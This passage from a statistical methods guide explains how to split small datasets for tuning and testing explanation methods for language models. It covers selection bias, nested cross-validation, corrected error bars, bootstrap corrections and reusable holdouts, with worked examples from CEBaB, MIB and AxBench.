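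Calling the early work a preliminary study doesn't remove the bias if that work used the test examples. Cawley and Talbot tested this by choosing settings on all the data before splitting it for evaluation. The estimated error was too low on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.2 points, although they tuned only two settings.

### What to disclose, and which claims survive

Fregonara and colleagues want researchers who tune on test data to say so, though they don't want the practice to become normal. An admission is more useful if it includes enough detail to judge the size of the bias. For each method, a paper should state how many settings or prompts the researchers tried, including abandoned ones, and whether they revised them after seeing results. Random seeds count as settings if someone picked the best one. The paper should also give the score of a default setting chosen beforehand, or the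 average over all settings, and the share of examples on which the settings disagree.

The disagreement rate gives a rough upper limit on the bias, because for settings of similar quality the formula above is the same as

selection bias = c × √(q/2n).

If the best of ten prompts scored 84% on 100 examples and the prompts disagreed with each other on 6.4% of them, the bias from picking the best one is at most about 2.8 points. A fairer estimate is then between 81% and 84%, plus the usual margin of error. This calculation works for a fixed list of prompts, but not for a chain of revisions where each prompt depends on what the last one got wrong.

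Some conclusions don't need a correction. The table assumes that the researchers tried ten settings of method A on 100 test examples.

| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| A's explanations are faithful 84% of the time | No, the score is probably too high |
| A beats B, which had no tuning, by two points | No, selection alone could produce this gap |
| A beats B by two points after equal tuning | Only as a weak hint, since 100 examples can't establish so small a gap |
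| A beats B by 15 points | Yes, the gap is much larger than any likely bias |
| A loses clearly to B, which had no tuning | Yes, because the bias favoured A |
| A's winning setting is a sensible one to use | Yes, as much as if 100 validation examples had picked it |

On LIBERTy, rewriting by a language model had a larger error than the label-trained matcher on all three datasets. The matcher's lead would stand even if Toker and colleagues had picked the best of their four prompts on the test texts, because that would have favored the rewriting.

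Someone who only wants a good prompt can use every available example to choose it, because tuning on the test examples does not make the choice worse. But to report how well that prompt works, they need examples that were not used to choose it.

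## How much of a small dataset should go to validation?

Keeping some examples for validation avoids selection bias but leaves fewer for testing the method. A small dataset may not have enough for both.

Suppose an evaluator has 400 independent examples and wants to know whether method A is more faithful than method B. A has two settings. The better one beats B by five points, and the worse one ties with B. Each setting disagrees with B, and with the other setting, on 20% of examples. If the evaluator already knew which setting was better, they could test on all 400 examples and would have 61% power to detect A's lead. Power would fall to 49% with 300 test examples and to 35% with 200.

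### Choosing takes less evidence than proving

On m validation examples, the observed gap between the two settings averages d and has a standard error of √((q − d²)/m), where d is 0.05 and q is 0.20. The evaluator picks the right setting whenever the observed gap is above zero. The probability of that is

Φ(d√m / √(q − d²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve lying below x standard deviations. For 50 examples, x is 0.05 × 7.07/0.444, or 0.80, and the probability is 79%. A significance test on the same 50 examples would have only 12% power. Choosing needs the better setting to come out ahead by any amount, but a significant result needs a lead that chance would rarely produce. This is why validation can usually manage with the smaller share.

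The last column below multiplies the two probabilities to give the chance that the evaluator picks the better setting and then shows that it beats B.

| Validation | Test | Picks the better setting | Power if so | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 50% (a coin toss) | 61% | 30% |
| 50 | 350 | 79% | 55% | 43% |
| 100 | 300 | 87% | 49% | 43% |
| 200 | 200 | 94% | 35% | 33% |

With 400 examples, the best split puts about 60 in validation, and anything from 30 to 100 works nearly as well. An even split is only slightly better than choosing the setting by coin toss and testing on all 400. Even the best split fails more often than it succeeds, because 400 examples are too few to detect a five-point difference reliably.

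If B also has settings, the evaluator can choose them on the same validation examples, so comparing more methods doesn't require a larger validation split.

### More settings, bigger gaps and good defaults

How much data should go to validation depends on the choice it is used to make. The next table gives the chance of both successes in two other cases. In one, A has ten settings, and the best is five points ahead of nine equally good others. In the other, A has two settings, ten points apart. In both cases, A's best setting still leads B by five points, and any two settings still disagree on 20% of examples.

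| Validation examples | Two settings, 5 points apart | Ten settings, best is 5 points ahead | Two settings, 10 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 6% | 30% |
| 50 | 43% | 21% | 52% |
| 100 | 43% | 26% | 49% |
| 150 | 39% | 28% | 42% |
| 200 | 33% | 26% | 35% |

With ten settings, validating on 50 examples identifies the best one only 38% of the time, and validating on 200 identifies it 75% of the time. The best split now puts about 150 examples in validation. With a ten-point gap, 50 examples are enough to identify the best setting 95% of the time, and a larger validation split mostly wastes test data.

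A very small gap between settings is also a reason to use few examples for validation. If the two settings are one point apart, validation on even 200 examples finds the better one only 62% of the time, but choosing the worse one loses only one point.

Using a good default setting can work better than choosing one by validation. Suppose earlier work suggests a setting with a 75% chance of being the better of the two. Using it and testing on all 400 examples gives a 46% chance of success, which is higher than for any split in the first example. The evaluator could also keep a few examples for validation and abandon the default only if the alternative does clearly better on them. When the default is only moderately trustworthy, this would work slightly better than relying on either the default or validation alone.

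### Why no fixed percentage is right

People often ask for a rule such as 20% for validation. In the first example, with two settings five points apart, that rule would work out as follows:

| Dataset | Validation | Picks the better setting | Test | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 69% | 80 | 17% |
| 400 | 80 | 84% | 320 | 52% |
| 4,000 | 800 | over 99% | 3,200 | over 99% |

The probabilities depend on the number of examples in each split, and a percentage sets only the ratio between the splits. Almost any sensible division works with 4,000 examples, but none works with 100. An evaluator with so few examples would do better to compare fewer settings or use a default than to look for the ideal percentage.

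The split also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A team that only wants to use method A needs little test data, but a team claiming that A beats B needs most of the data for the test.

### Keeping related examples together

Counterfactual pairs made from the same source example are not independent, so the evaluator should put them all in the same split. If one version of a sarcastic review is in validation and another is in the test split, a setting that happens to suit that review will score better on both.

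The size of this leak is easy to work out for a simple case. Take 400 pairs from 100 reviews, four from each, and put two pairs from every review in validation and two in the test split. Let ρ be the intraclass correlation, within a review, of the differences between settings. The share of the winning setting's validation luck that reappears on the test split is then

2ρ/(1 + ρ).

If ρ is 0.4, the share is 57%, so a setting whose validation score was three points too high because of selection would still score about 1.7 points too high on the supposedly fresh test data. If ρ is 0.04, the share is only 8%.

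Dividing by review removes this leak, but the 400 pairs still come from only 100 reviews, so they aren't independent. Suppose 25 reviews (100 pairs) go to validation and 75 reviews (300 pairs) to testing. If ρ is 0.4, the chance of picking the better setting falls from 87% to 78%, and the power falls from 49% to 26%.

Edits by the same writer may also be similar. Someone who edits dozens of reviews may add the same phrase every time they make the service sound bad, and a method tuned on some of that person's edits may do well on the others. Ideally, each writer's texts would also stay in one split, but this is often impractical because one review may have several editors and each editor may work on many reviews. Keeping all versions of a review together, and all texts by a writer together, can then link most of the dataset into a single group.

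### How the makers of CEBaB divided it

Abraham and colleagues faced both problems with their restaurant reviews. They kept each original review in the same split as all its edited versions. If any text in a group lacked a majority label (at least three of the five raters' votes), they put the whole group in the training set. They then assigned the remaining texts at random.

The second rule keeps disputed texts out of the development (validation) and test splits, where they would make the scoring ambiguous. The test scores therefore cover only clear-cut reviews. About 12% of the texts are disputed, meaning they have no majority star rating, and a group contains six or seven texts on average. If the disputed texts were scattered at random, more than half the groups would contain at least one. This largely explains why training received 1,755 of the 2,299 groups.

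They let writers appear in more than one split because they considered this compromise necessary to keep the development and test splits large. This was reasonable, since the 15 busiest writers account for about 3,700 texts, and moving even a few of them in or out of the test split would have changed it drastically.

Abraham and colleagues trained a language model to identify the author of a text, to see whether writers left a recognizable mark. It was right 14% of the time among ten workers and 11% among 15, compared with 10% and 7% for guessing. They reasonably concluded that any such artifact is limited, although a model can fail to recognize a writer whose habits still affect an explanation method. The overlap in writers could matter most for a method that learns from the edits. Gat and colleagues trained their best generator, T5, on edits from the training split, and some of the same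 people probably wrote the edits that served as its test references.

Papers give different sizes for these splits, which can look like an error:

| Texts | Abraham and colleagues | Gat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training, all versions | 11,728 | used to train T5, size not given |
| Training, one text per group | 1,755 | 1,463 |
| Development and test together | 3,361 | 3,360 |

The first paper doesn't list the development and test splits separately, but subtracting the 11,728 training texts from the total of 15,089 leaves 3,361 for the two combined. Gat and colleagues report 1,672 texts for development and 1,688 for testing, which add up to 3,360, one fewer.

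The training sets of 11,728 and 1,755 texts are versions of the same split. The smaller one takes a single text from each group, so that a model can't learn the effect of an edit by seeing a review before and after it. The further drop to 1,463 probably comes from leaving out texts without a majority star rating, as Abraham and colleagues did when they trained their own classifiers. All of these texts are in the training set, where they make up roughly 15%. Removing that share from 1,755 would take out about 270 texts, close to the 292 that are missing.

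### What other evaluations do

The shares in *MIB*, the benchmark for methods that study models from the inside, vary widely from task to task:

| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Science questions (harder set) | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |
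| Multiple-choice questions about colors | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Researchers find circuits on the training split and tune their methods on the validation split. They can check their progress on the public test set, which makes it a second validation set in practice. Nobody outside the benchmark can see the private test set. To get a score on it, researchers upload their circuits, and the benchmark's system evaluates them.

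The benchmark also limits overlap between splits. For indirect object identification, each of the four splits has its own sentence templates, names, objects and places. When a counterfactual for a color question replaces the noun, the new noun comes from another question in the same split.

*MIB*'s scoring rule also reduces the need for validation data. Finding a circuit normally requires choosing its size, but *MIB* scores each method across a range of circuit sizes and combines the results, so nobody has to use validation examples to choose one.

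Keeping a small test set private doesn't make its scores more precise. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition that used these private sets. On the color questions, with the small model Qwen 2.5, the top method scored 1.19 on one measure and two others scored 1.16. These scores come from 50 questions and have no error bars. If two methods disagreed on 20% of 50 pass/fail questions, a paired comparison would have 80% power only for gaps of about 17 percentage points or more. The order of the top three methods on this task may well be due to chance.

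The steering benchmark AxBench (Wu et al.) uses five of each concept's ten instructions to choose among 14 steering strengths and the other five to score the chosen strength. Prompting has no strength to choose, but AxBench scores it on the same number of instructions as the other methods.

This division avoids inflated scores, but it probably puts the steering methods at a disadvantage. Scores run from 0 to 2. If the difference between two strengths varies across instructions with a standard deviation of 0.6, a strength that is truly 0.3 better will score higher on five instructions only 87% of the time, and there are 13 other strengths to beat. The average over 500 concepts is then a precise estimate of how well a method works when tuned on five instructions, which is lower than its score at the best strength. Prompting has no strength to tune, so its score isn't reduced. It averages 0.89,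 against 0.54 for the best steering method, and poor choices of strength are unlikely to explain all of that gap. But they might explain the gap in one layer of the smaller model, where the scores are 0.70 and 0.63.

AxBench could use eight instructions to choose a strength and two for scoring without losing much precision, because its final score averages so many concepts. It would then choose the better strength 92% of the time. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 within a concept and concept averages have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the overall score would rise only from 0.018 to 0.023.

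Wu and colleagues tuned other settings, such as learning rates, on ten concepts that overlap with the 500. This isn't ideal, but it does little harm because those ten make up at most 2% of the average.

Tsialis, Limmer and colleagues (2026) used most of their data for testing in *Large Language Models for Automated Cross-Domain Machine Learning Task Type Identification*, a study from outside explanation research. They asked language models to read part of a dataset and identify the kind of prediction problem it posed, so each of their 625 examples was a whole dataset. They used 20% of the examples to develop the prompts and data format by hand, 20% to choose among models and configurations, and 60% for a single final test. The development split could be much smaller than an ordinary training split because they didn't train the models.

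The same is true of many explanation methods, since writing a prompt or choosing a threshold changes nothing inside the model. Having two smaller splits also works well for prompts revised by hand, because a researcher can read every failure in the development split, then compare the finished prompts on selection examples that weren't used to write them. However, this division makes the test set smaller. With 400 examples, it would leave 240 for testing, and the power in the first example would be 41%.

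### The luck of the split

Two evaluators with the same 400 examples can reach different conclusions because they divided them differently. Suppose A's best setting leads B by exactly five points across all 400. If s is the standard deviation of the per-example differences, the gap on t examples drawn at random from N has a standard deviation of

s√((1/t)(1 − t/N)).

With 300 test examples, that is 1.3 points. A gap must exceed about 5.1 points to be significant at this size, so slightly fewer than half of all random splits would give a significant result and the rest would not, although the data and methods are identical.

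Validation results are even less stable. If A's two settings differ by five points across all 400 examples, the worse setting would score higher on the 50 validation examples in about one random split in five.

Fregonara and colleagues drew a new split for every run, and a model's score on RTE varied between runs with a standard deviation of roughly two to three points. At 70% accuracy, the choice of the 509 or so test examples would by itself produce a standard deviation of two points. Retraining and different choices of settings also contributed to the variation.

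In Tsialis and colleagues' results for ordinary tables, the ranking of models changed between splits. GPT-5.3 did best on the validation split, but on the test split it scored 0.97 and the much smaller Qwen3-14B scored 0.98. If the splits were proportional, the test split had about 196 tables, so a difference of 0.01 is about two tables. Tsialis and colleagues resampled each split 1,000 times to estimate the uncertainty of their scores. This accounts for chance in which datasets the test split contains, but it treats the chosen configurations as fixed.

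*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of counterfactual explanation methods for tabular data, lists inconsistent data splits among the reasons why rankings of these methods are unstable. It uses this to argue for a shared protocol but doesn't measure how much the splits contribute. Its protocol divides each dataset into five parts and tests on each in turn. The smallest dataset has 178 wines of three kinds, and the benchmark explains only wines of one kind, by finding changes that would get them classified as another. Each part would contain about 10 to 14 wines to explain, so scores could easily differ a lot between parts.

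A published split, like the ones in CEBaB and *MIB*, makes results from different papers comparable because every method uses the same validation and test examples, though these may by chance favor one method. An evaluator who makes a new split should draw it once, before running any method, and publish the list of examples in each part. Drawing several splits and keeping the one with the best result would introduce selection bias again.

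### When stratifying helps

Stratifying means splitting the examples so that each category makes up the same proportion of every split. It helps most when a category is small and the score depends heavily on it.

Tsialis and colleagues stratified their datasets, which fall into six categories. The smallest category has 61, so a proportional validation split gets about 12 of them. A purely random split would usually have included between six and 18. Their main score weights every category equally, so a sixth of it could have depended on six examples. Similarly, CEBaB's test split is expected to contain about 23 noise pairs, but random assignment could easily have produced 15 or 30.

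The benefit of stratifying for an overall score depends on how much the categories differ. Suppose a method passes 90% of short reviews and 50% of long ones, and the dataset has equal numbers of each. The variance of a single result is 0.21, of which 0.04 comes from the difference between short and long reviews. Stratifying by length removes that 0.04, which reduces the standard deviation of the score across splits by about 10%.

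Stratifying helps much less when comparing two methods, because pairing has already removed most of the variation that stratifying would remove. For example, if A leads B by eight points on short reviews and two points on long ones, review length accounts for less than 1% of the variance in the paired results.

The categories must come from facts known before the evaluation, such as the concept that an edit changes. The evaluator should still assign each source example as a whole to one split, and this limits how many categories they can balance. With 25 reviews in the validation split and 24 kinds of concept change, no assignment of whole reviews can balance every kind, so it is better to balance the two or three rarest and leave the rest to chance.

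## Can the same examples be used for both tuning and testing?

In the case with 400 examples and two settings five points apart, the best single split gave the evaluator a 43% chance of choosing the better setting and showing that it beat method B. Someone who already knew the better setting could have tested it on all 400 examples and had a 61% chance of showing that it beat method B. Several designs can recover part of that difference, some more safely than others.

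### Settings fixed in advance

The simplest design is to take each method's settings from its original paper, or choose them on another dataset, and use every example for testing. The usual confidence intervals and paired tests then need no correction for tuning, because the test examples played no part in choosing the settings. The score describes the method only at those settings, and other settings may give a much better score.

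How much this loses depends on whether the same settings do well on both datasets. Suppose the true scores of ten settings vary with a standard deviation of three points. The best of the ten is then 1.54 × 3 = 4.6 points above the average setting. If the evaluator uses the setting that did best on another large dataset, and the true scores on the two datasets have correlation r, the expected gain is r × 4.6 points. The table compares this gain with the gain from tuning on examples from the new dataset, assuming a pass rate of 80% and errors correlated at 0.8.

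| How the evaluator chooses | Expected gain over an average setting |
|---|---|
| Knows the best setting | 4.6 points |
| Another large dataset, r = 0.8 | 3.7 points |
| Another large dataset, r = 0.5 | 2.3 points |
| 100 examples from the new dataset | 4.0 points |
| 50 examples from the new dataset | 3.5 points |

Borrowed settings are therefore as good as tuning on 50 new examples if r is about 0.76. An r that high seems plausible for two sets of restaurant reviews, but less so for reviews and medical records. Borrowing can also be unfair. If A's developers chose its defaults on very similar data and B's developers didn't, part of A's lead comes from the defaults.

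An evaluator who can't defend any single default can average over several. Wankmüller (2022), in *Drawing Causal Inferences About Performance Effects in NLP*, argues that researchers usually want to know how a method performs in general, but test it in only a few systems. Wankmüller proposes defining a population of systems, drawing some at random, running each one once with method A and once with method B, and averaging the differences. For explanation methods, the systems could differ in the model they explain or the prompt template they share. The average involves no selection, but it describes typical rather than careful use.

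Even after fixing the settings, an evaluator still has other choices to make, such as how to score the methods. Abraham and colleagues used three distances, and a different method won on each, so an evaluator who picked the distance after seeing the results could have chosen which method won. Picking it that way mixes exploratory and confirmatory analysis, which *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) lists among the sources of overfitting.

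A written analysis plan, dated before the first run, lets readers tell which results came from planned analyses and which came from later ones. It should list the settings, the main score, the statistical test, the comparisons and the rules for excluding examples. It can also include a fallback, such as halving a steering strength if it makes more than a tenth of the outputs incoherent. The evaluator can still run other analyses, and the plan doesn't make the results more precise.

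### Nested cross-validation

Cross-validation uses every example for both purposes, but never for both at once. With 400 examples and five outer folds, it works like this:

1. Divide the examples into five folds of 80, keeping all pairs from one source example in the same fold.
2. Put the first fold aside, score every setting on the other 320 examples, and choose the best.
3. Run the chosen setting on the 80 examples in the first fold and record the results.
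4. Do the same for each of the other four folds.
5. Average the 400 recorded results.

The evaluator tests each example once, with a setting chosen on other examples. If a method needs training, step 2 requires a second round of cross-validation inside the 320 examples, which is why the procedure is called nested. With ten settings and four inner folds, that takes 200 training runs, plus five to train the method with the selected settings. A method that needs only a prompt or a threshold takes much less computation, because the evaluator runs every setting on every example once and calculates the rest from the stored results.

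The result estimates how well the tuning procedure, "take the best of these settings on 320 examples", works on new data. It is not the score of any one threshold, because three folds might choose 0.3 and two might choose 0.5. To choose a setting for use, the evaluator applies the same procedure to all 400 examples. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove a related result for ordinary linear regression: cross-validation estimates the average error over many possible training sets better than it estimates the error of the model actually fitted.

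Nested cross-validation works well in the 400-example comparison. Each choice of setting uses 320 examples, enough to find the better one 98% of the time, and the test uses all 400. The test's power is roughly 60%, close to what it would be if the evaluator had known the better setting from the start.

Nested cross-validation can still give an inflated score for methods that need no training. If the same setting wins in all five folds, the recorded results are that setting's results on all 400 examples, so the nested score is identical to the score from tuning on the test data. Even with two equally good settings, this happens in about half of all datasets. In the other half, the nested score tends to be too low, and the two errors cancel on average. With two settings that disagree on 20% of 400 examples, the inflation is only about a point. It could be much larger with many settings and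 few examples, so agreement across folds doesn't prove that a score is free of selection bias.

Nested cross-validation also fails when a person revises the prompts, because a researcher who has read the failures in fold 1 will still remember them when tuning prompts that will be tested on fold 1. A language model that rewrites prompts automatically can start afresh for each fold, provided it sees only that fold's 320 tuning examples.

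### Error bars for cross-validated scores

The five results are not independent, because any two folds share 240 of their 320 tuning examples, and each fold's test examples are used to choose the settings for the other four.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, show what this does to the standard error. Let n be the number of examples and m the number in each fold. The variance of the cross-validated score is

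σ²/n + ω(m − 1)/n + γ(n − m)/n,

where σ² is the variance of a single result, ω is the covariance of two results in the same fold, and γ is the covariance of two results in different folds. The ordinary formula keeps only the first term. For 400 pass/fail results at a score of 80%, that term is 0.16/400, or 0.0004. The last term is 0.8γ, so a γ of 0.0005 would double the variance. That is a correlation of only 0.3% between results in different folds.

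Their main theorem is that no formula can estimate this variance without bias for every possible distribution. An estimate has to combine three averages: the squared results, the products of results in the same fold, and the products of results in different folds. The expected value of each contains μ², the square of the unknown true average. Reproducing the variance requires weights of 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n, which add up to 1, but μ² cancels only if the weights add up to 0. Dividing the data into folds again doesn't help, because the new folds contain the same examples.

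The theorem doesn't quantify the error, but in simulations of linear regression with ten folds, Bengio and Grandvalet found that ignoring the covariances could produce an error about as large as the variance itself. The error was largest when the data contained outliers, which made the fitted model depend heavily on the particular training examples. It nearly vanished on large, well-behaved datasets, where every fold produced nearly the same model.

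The same applies to choosing settings. If one setting is clearly best, tuning picks it in every fold and the ordinary standard error is about right. Suppose instead that A's two settings and B are all equally faithful, and any two of them disagree on 20% of examples. If the dataset happens to favor one of A's settings, tuning will pick that setting in most folds, and A will score higher in most folds as a result. This makes the variance of A's measured lead about 24% larger than the ordinary formula gives, and a test at the 5% level gives a false positive 7% or 8% of the time.

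Some researchers draw many random splits instead of five folds, and treat the results as independent. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, correct for the overlap. If S is the standard deviation of the results over J splits, each with n₁ tuning examples and n₂ test examples, the corrected standard error is

S√(1/J + n₂/n₁).

Suppose an evaluator splits 400 examples into 320 and 80 fifteen times, and A leads by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation between splits of 4.4 points. The uncorrected standard error is 4.4/√15, or 1.1 points, so the lead looks highly significant (p below 0.1%). The corrected standard error is 4.4√(1/15 + 80/320), or 2.5 points, which raises the p-value to about 6%. Without the correction, the evaluator could make almost any lead significant by drawing more splits. The corrected standard error never falls below 2.2 points, which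 is what a single paired comparison on all 400 examples would give at 20% disagreement.

Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction on 500 samples of 300 examples each from a letter-recognition dataset. The uncorrected test rejected true null hypotheses far more often than its nominal 10%, while the corrected test stayed close to 10%. Using more than 15 splits added little power. The correction assumes that only the number of training examples matters, not which ones are used, so it can err in either direction when training is unstable.

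More recent work has looked for better intervals. Bates and colleagues give an example with 90 observations and 1,000 features in which ordinary 90% intervals missed the true error 31% of the time. The intervals would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve 90% coverage. Their remedy is to estimate the variance of the cross-validation result by repeating the whole cross-validation on many subsets of the data. They call this nested cross-validation too, but unlike the usual method of that name, it doesn't choose settings. It requires many model fits, and *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) looks for a quicker way to do it for one family of models.

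Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, prove that simpler intervals become exact as the dataset grows if the learning algorithm is stable. Stable roughly means that changing one training example hardly changes the algorithm's predictions. The intervals cover the average true error of the models fitted in the folds, not the error of the procedure on new datasets. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, compared 13 kinds of interval on 19 prediction problems, and the kind from Bayle and colleagues performed very well.

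That is encouraging for explanation methods with one clearly best setting. Tied settings violate the stability condition, because a single example can change which one is chosen. An evaluator should report which setting each fold chose and how far it scored ahead of the next best, and treat a p-value of 4% as weak evidence if the top settings were nearly tied.

### Correcting the best score

Another option is to tune on all the examples and report the best setting's score minus an estimate of the selection bias. Unlike nested cross-validation, this gives a score for one particular setting. Statisticians have proposed several such corrections, and one of the easiest to understand repeats the selection on bootstrap resamples.

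Suppose the evaluator has run ten settings on 100 examples. They draw 100 of these examples with replacement, find the setting that scores best on the new sample, and subtract its score on the original 100 from its score on the new sample. The difference is usually positive, because the setting was chosen on the new sample. The average difference over a thousand repetitions estimates the selection bias. If the original winner scored 84% and the average difference is 1.9 points, the corrected score is 82.1%. This requires no new model runs. If several pairs come from the same source example, the evaluator should resample whole source examples instead of individual pairs.

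The bootstrap underestimates the bias from choosing the best setting because it treats the original scores as the true ones. Ten equally good settings will score differently on 100 examples by chance. The bootstrap treats these differences as real, so it understates how much chance affected the choice. The following averages assume ten settings with a pass rate around 80% and errors correlated at 0.8.

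| Examples | Equal settings: true bias | Bootstrap estimate | Settings vary by 3 points: true bias | Bootstrap estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When the settings are equally good, the bootstrap correction removes about 70% of the bias at any sample size. With 1,000 examples, the remaining 0.3 points hardly matter, but with 30 examples the corrected score is still 1.4 points too high on average. In a sample that small, one setting may also pass every example while the others don't. That setting then passes every example in every resample too, so the estimated bias is close to zero and the score is barely corrected.

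The upper limit from the disagreement rate, c√(q/2n), errs the other way because it assumes that the settings are equally good. The evaluator can subtract each estimate in turn and report the range. For ten settings on 100 examples, the correction would usually be between one and three points. Neither correction works for a prompt that a researcher revised by hand, because nobody can rerun the researcher's decisions on a thousand resampled datasets.

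### A reusable holdout

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) make hand revision safer by limiting what the researcher can learn from the test examples, which they call the holdout. The researcher can study a separate set of tuning examples freely but can query the holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout.

For each new prompt, Thresholdout calculates the average score on the tuning set and on the holdout set. It compares the difference between the two averages with a threshold that has random noise added. If the difference is smaller than the threshold, it returns the tuning score, so the researcher learns only that the holdout score was close. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget reaches zero, it stops returning scores.

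The noise hides the influence of any single holdout example, so the researcher can't fit a prompt to individual cases. Dwork and colleagues prove that every answer is close to the true score with high probability, no matter how the researcher chooses each question. This holds as long as the number of badly overfitted questions stays within the budget. The total number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout.

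They demonstrated Thresholdout on random data, with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 variables unrelated to the label. An analyst who used an ordinary holdout to help select 500 variables, then tested the resulting classifier on the same holdout, got an accuracy of over 63%, although the true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed near 50%. When 20 of the variables were related to the label, the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier.

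Few explanation studies have enough data for this. For ten questions, a budget of one and answers within ten points at 95% confidence, the theorem requires about a million holdout examples. A fresh sample for each question would take about 300 examples, or 3,000 in all. The experiment used much less noise than the theorem requires, so the theorem is very conservative. But a small holdout still needs more noise to hide the effect of a single example. One example can move an average by up to 0.2 points in a holdout of 500, compared with 0.02 points in a holdout of 5,000.

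The same paper also gives a weaker guarantee, that each holdout average is within ten points of the truth. With 500 holdout examples, even this requires adding noise with a standard deviation of 5.7 points to every score returned, while the standard error of an 80% score on 500 examples is only 1.8 points. The noise in the threshold check would have a standard deviation of about 25 points, so the check could hardly detect a prompt that had overfitted by five points.

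Rogers and colleagues confirmed that methods with guarantees of this kind often do worse than simply splitting the data into a fresh piece for each question. In their own method, Guess and Check, the analyst supplies a score and a margin of error, which are checked against the holdout. A failed check widens later margins. Guess and Check beat simple splitting only with about 2,000 examples or more.

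A second algorithm in Dwork and colleagues' paper, SparseValidate, is more practical for small studies because it adds no noise. It returns only yes or no and stops after a fixed number of failures. Suppose a researcher asks after each revision whether the holdout score is more than ten points below the tuning score, and agrees to stop at the first yes. Until then, every answer has been no, so the researcher has learned nothing from the holdout that could steer the next revision. With 400 holdout examples, Hoeffding's inequality then puts all of the first ten holdout scores within 8.7 points of their true values with 95% confidence, compared with 6.8 points for a single question. A colleague has to keep the holdout and give the answers, because the guarantee fails if the researcher sees the scores.

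### Generated examples for tuning

An evaluator can tune on a thousand counterfactual pairs written by a language model and keep every human-made pair for testing. This is the fixed-settings design again, with the generated pairs as the other dataset. The test score has no selection bias and measures how well the chosen setting performs on human-made pairs.

Tuning on generated pairs can still result in the wrong setting. The label-trained matcher was the best method on LIBERTy's generated texts, but on CEBaB's human edits its error was nearly twice that of rewriting by ChatGPT. Two thresholds of one method probably differ less than two methods do, but a prompt or threshold could also suit the generator's style. If true scores vary by three points, as before, a thousand generated pairs would work better than 50 human-made ones only if the correlation between the two kinds of data were nearly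 0.8.

Such a mistake lowers the method's score, so it doesn't undermine a claim that the method beats an untuned baseline. It does weaken a claim that the method performs poorly, because better tuning might have raised the score.

A mixed design reduces the risk. The evaluator uses generated pairs to cut ten settings to two, then 50 human-made pairs to choose between them. If the best setting is five points ahead and survives the first cut, the evaluator will pick it 79% of the time, compared with 38% when using the same 50 pairs to choose from all ten.

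As with any split, the generated pairs should come from different source examples than the test pairs. The generator should also be unrelated to the methods under test, so that its style doesn't favor one of them.

### Matching the design to the study

| Situation | Design | What the score describes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No settings, or defaults worth trusting | Test on every example, with a written plan | The method at that setting | The defaults suit one method better than another |
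| A few settings, nothing to train | Nested cross-validation | The tuning procedure | Near-ties between settings make the error bars too narrow |
| A few settings, and one of them needs its own score | Best score minus a correction | The chosen setting | The bootstrap removes too little of the bias |
| A method that needs training | Nested cross-validation with inner folds | The training and tuning procedure | Hundreds of training runs and unreliable error bars |
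| Prompts revised by hand | Separate development examples and one final test, with a few yes-or-no checks if the holdout is large enough | The finished prompt | Few examples left for the test |
| Pairs that a language model can generate | Tune on generated pairs, test on human-made ones | The chosen setting on human-made pairs | The best setting differs between the two |
| Thousands of examples and many rounds of revision | Guess and Check or Thresholdout | Each version the researcher asks about | Noisy answers |
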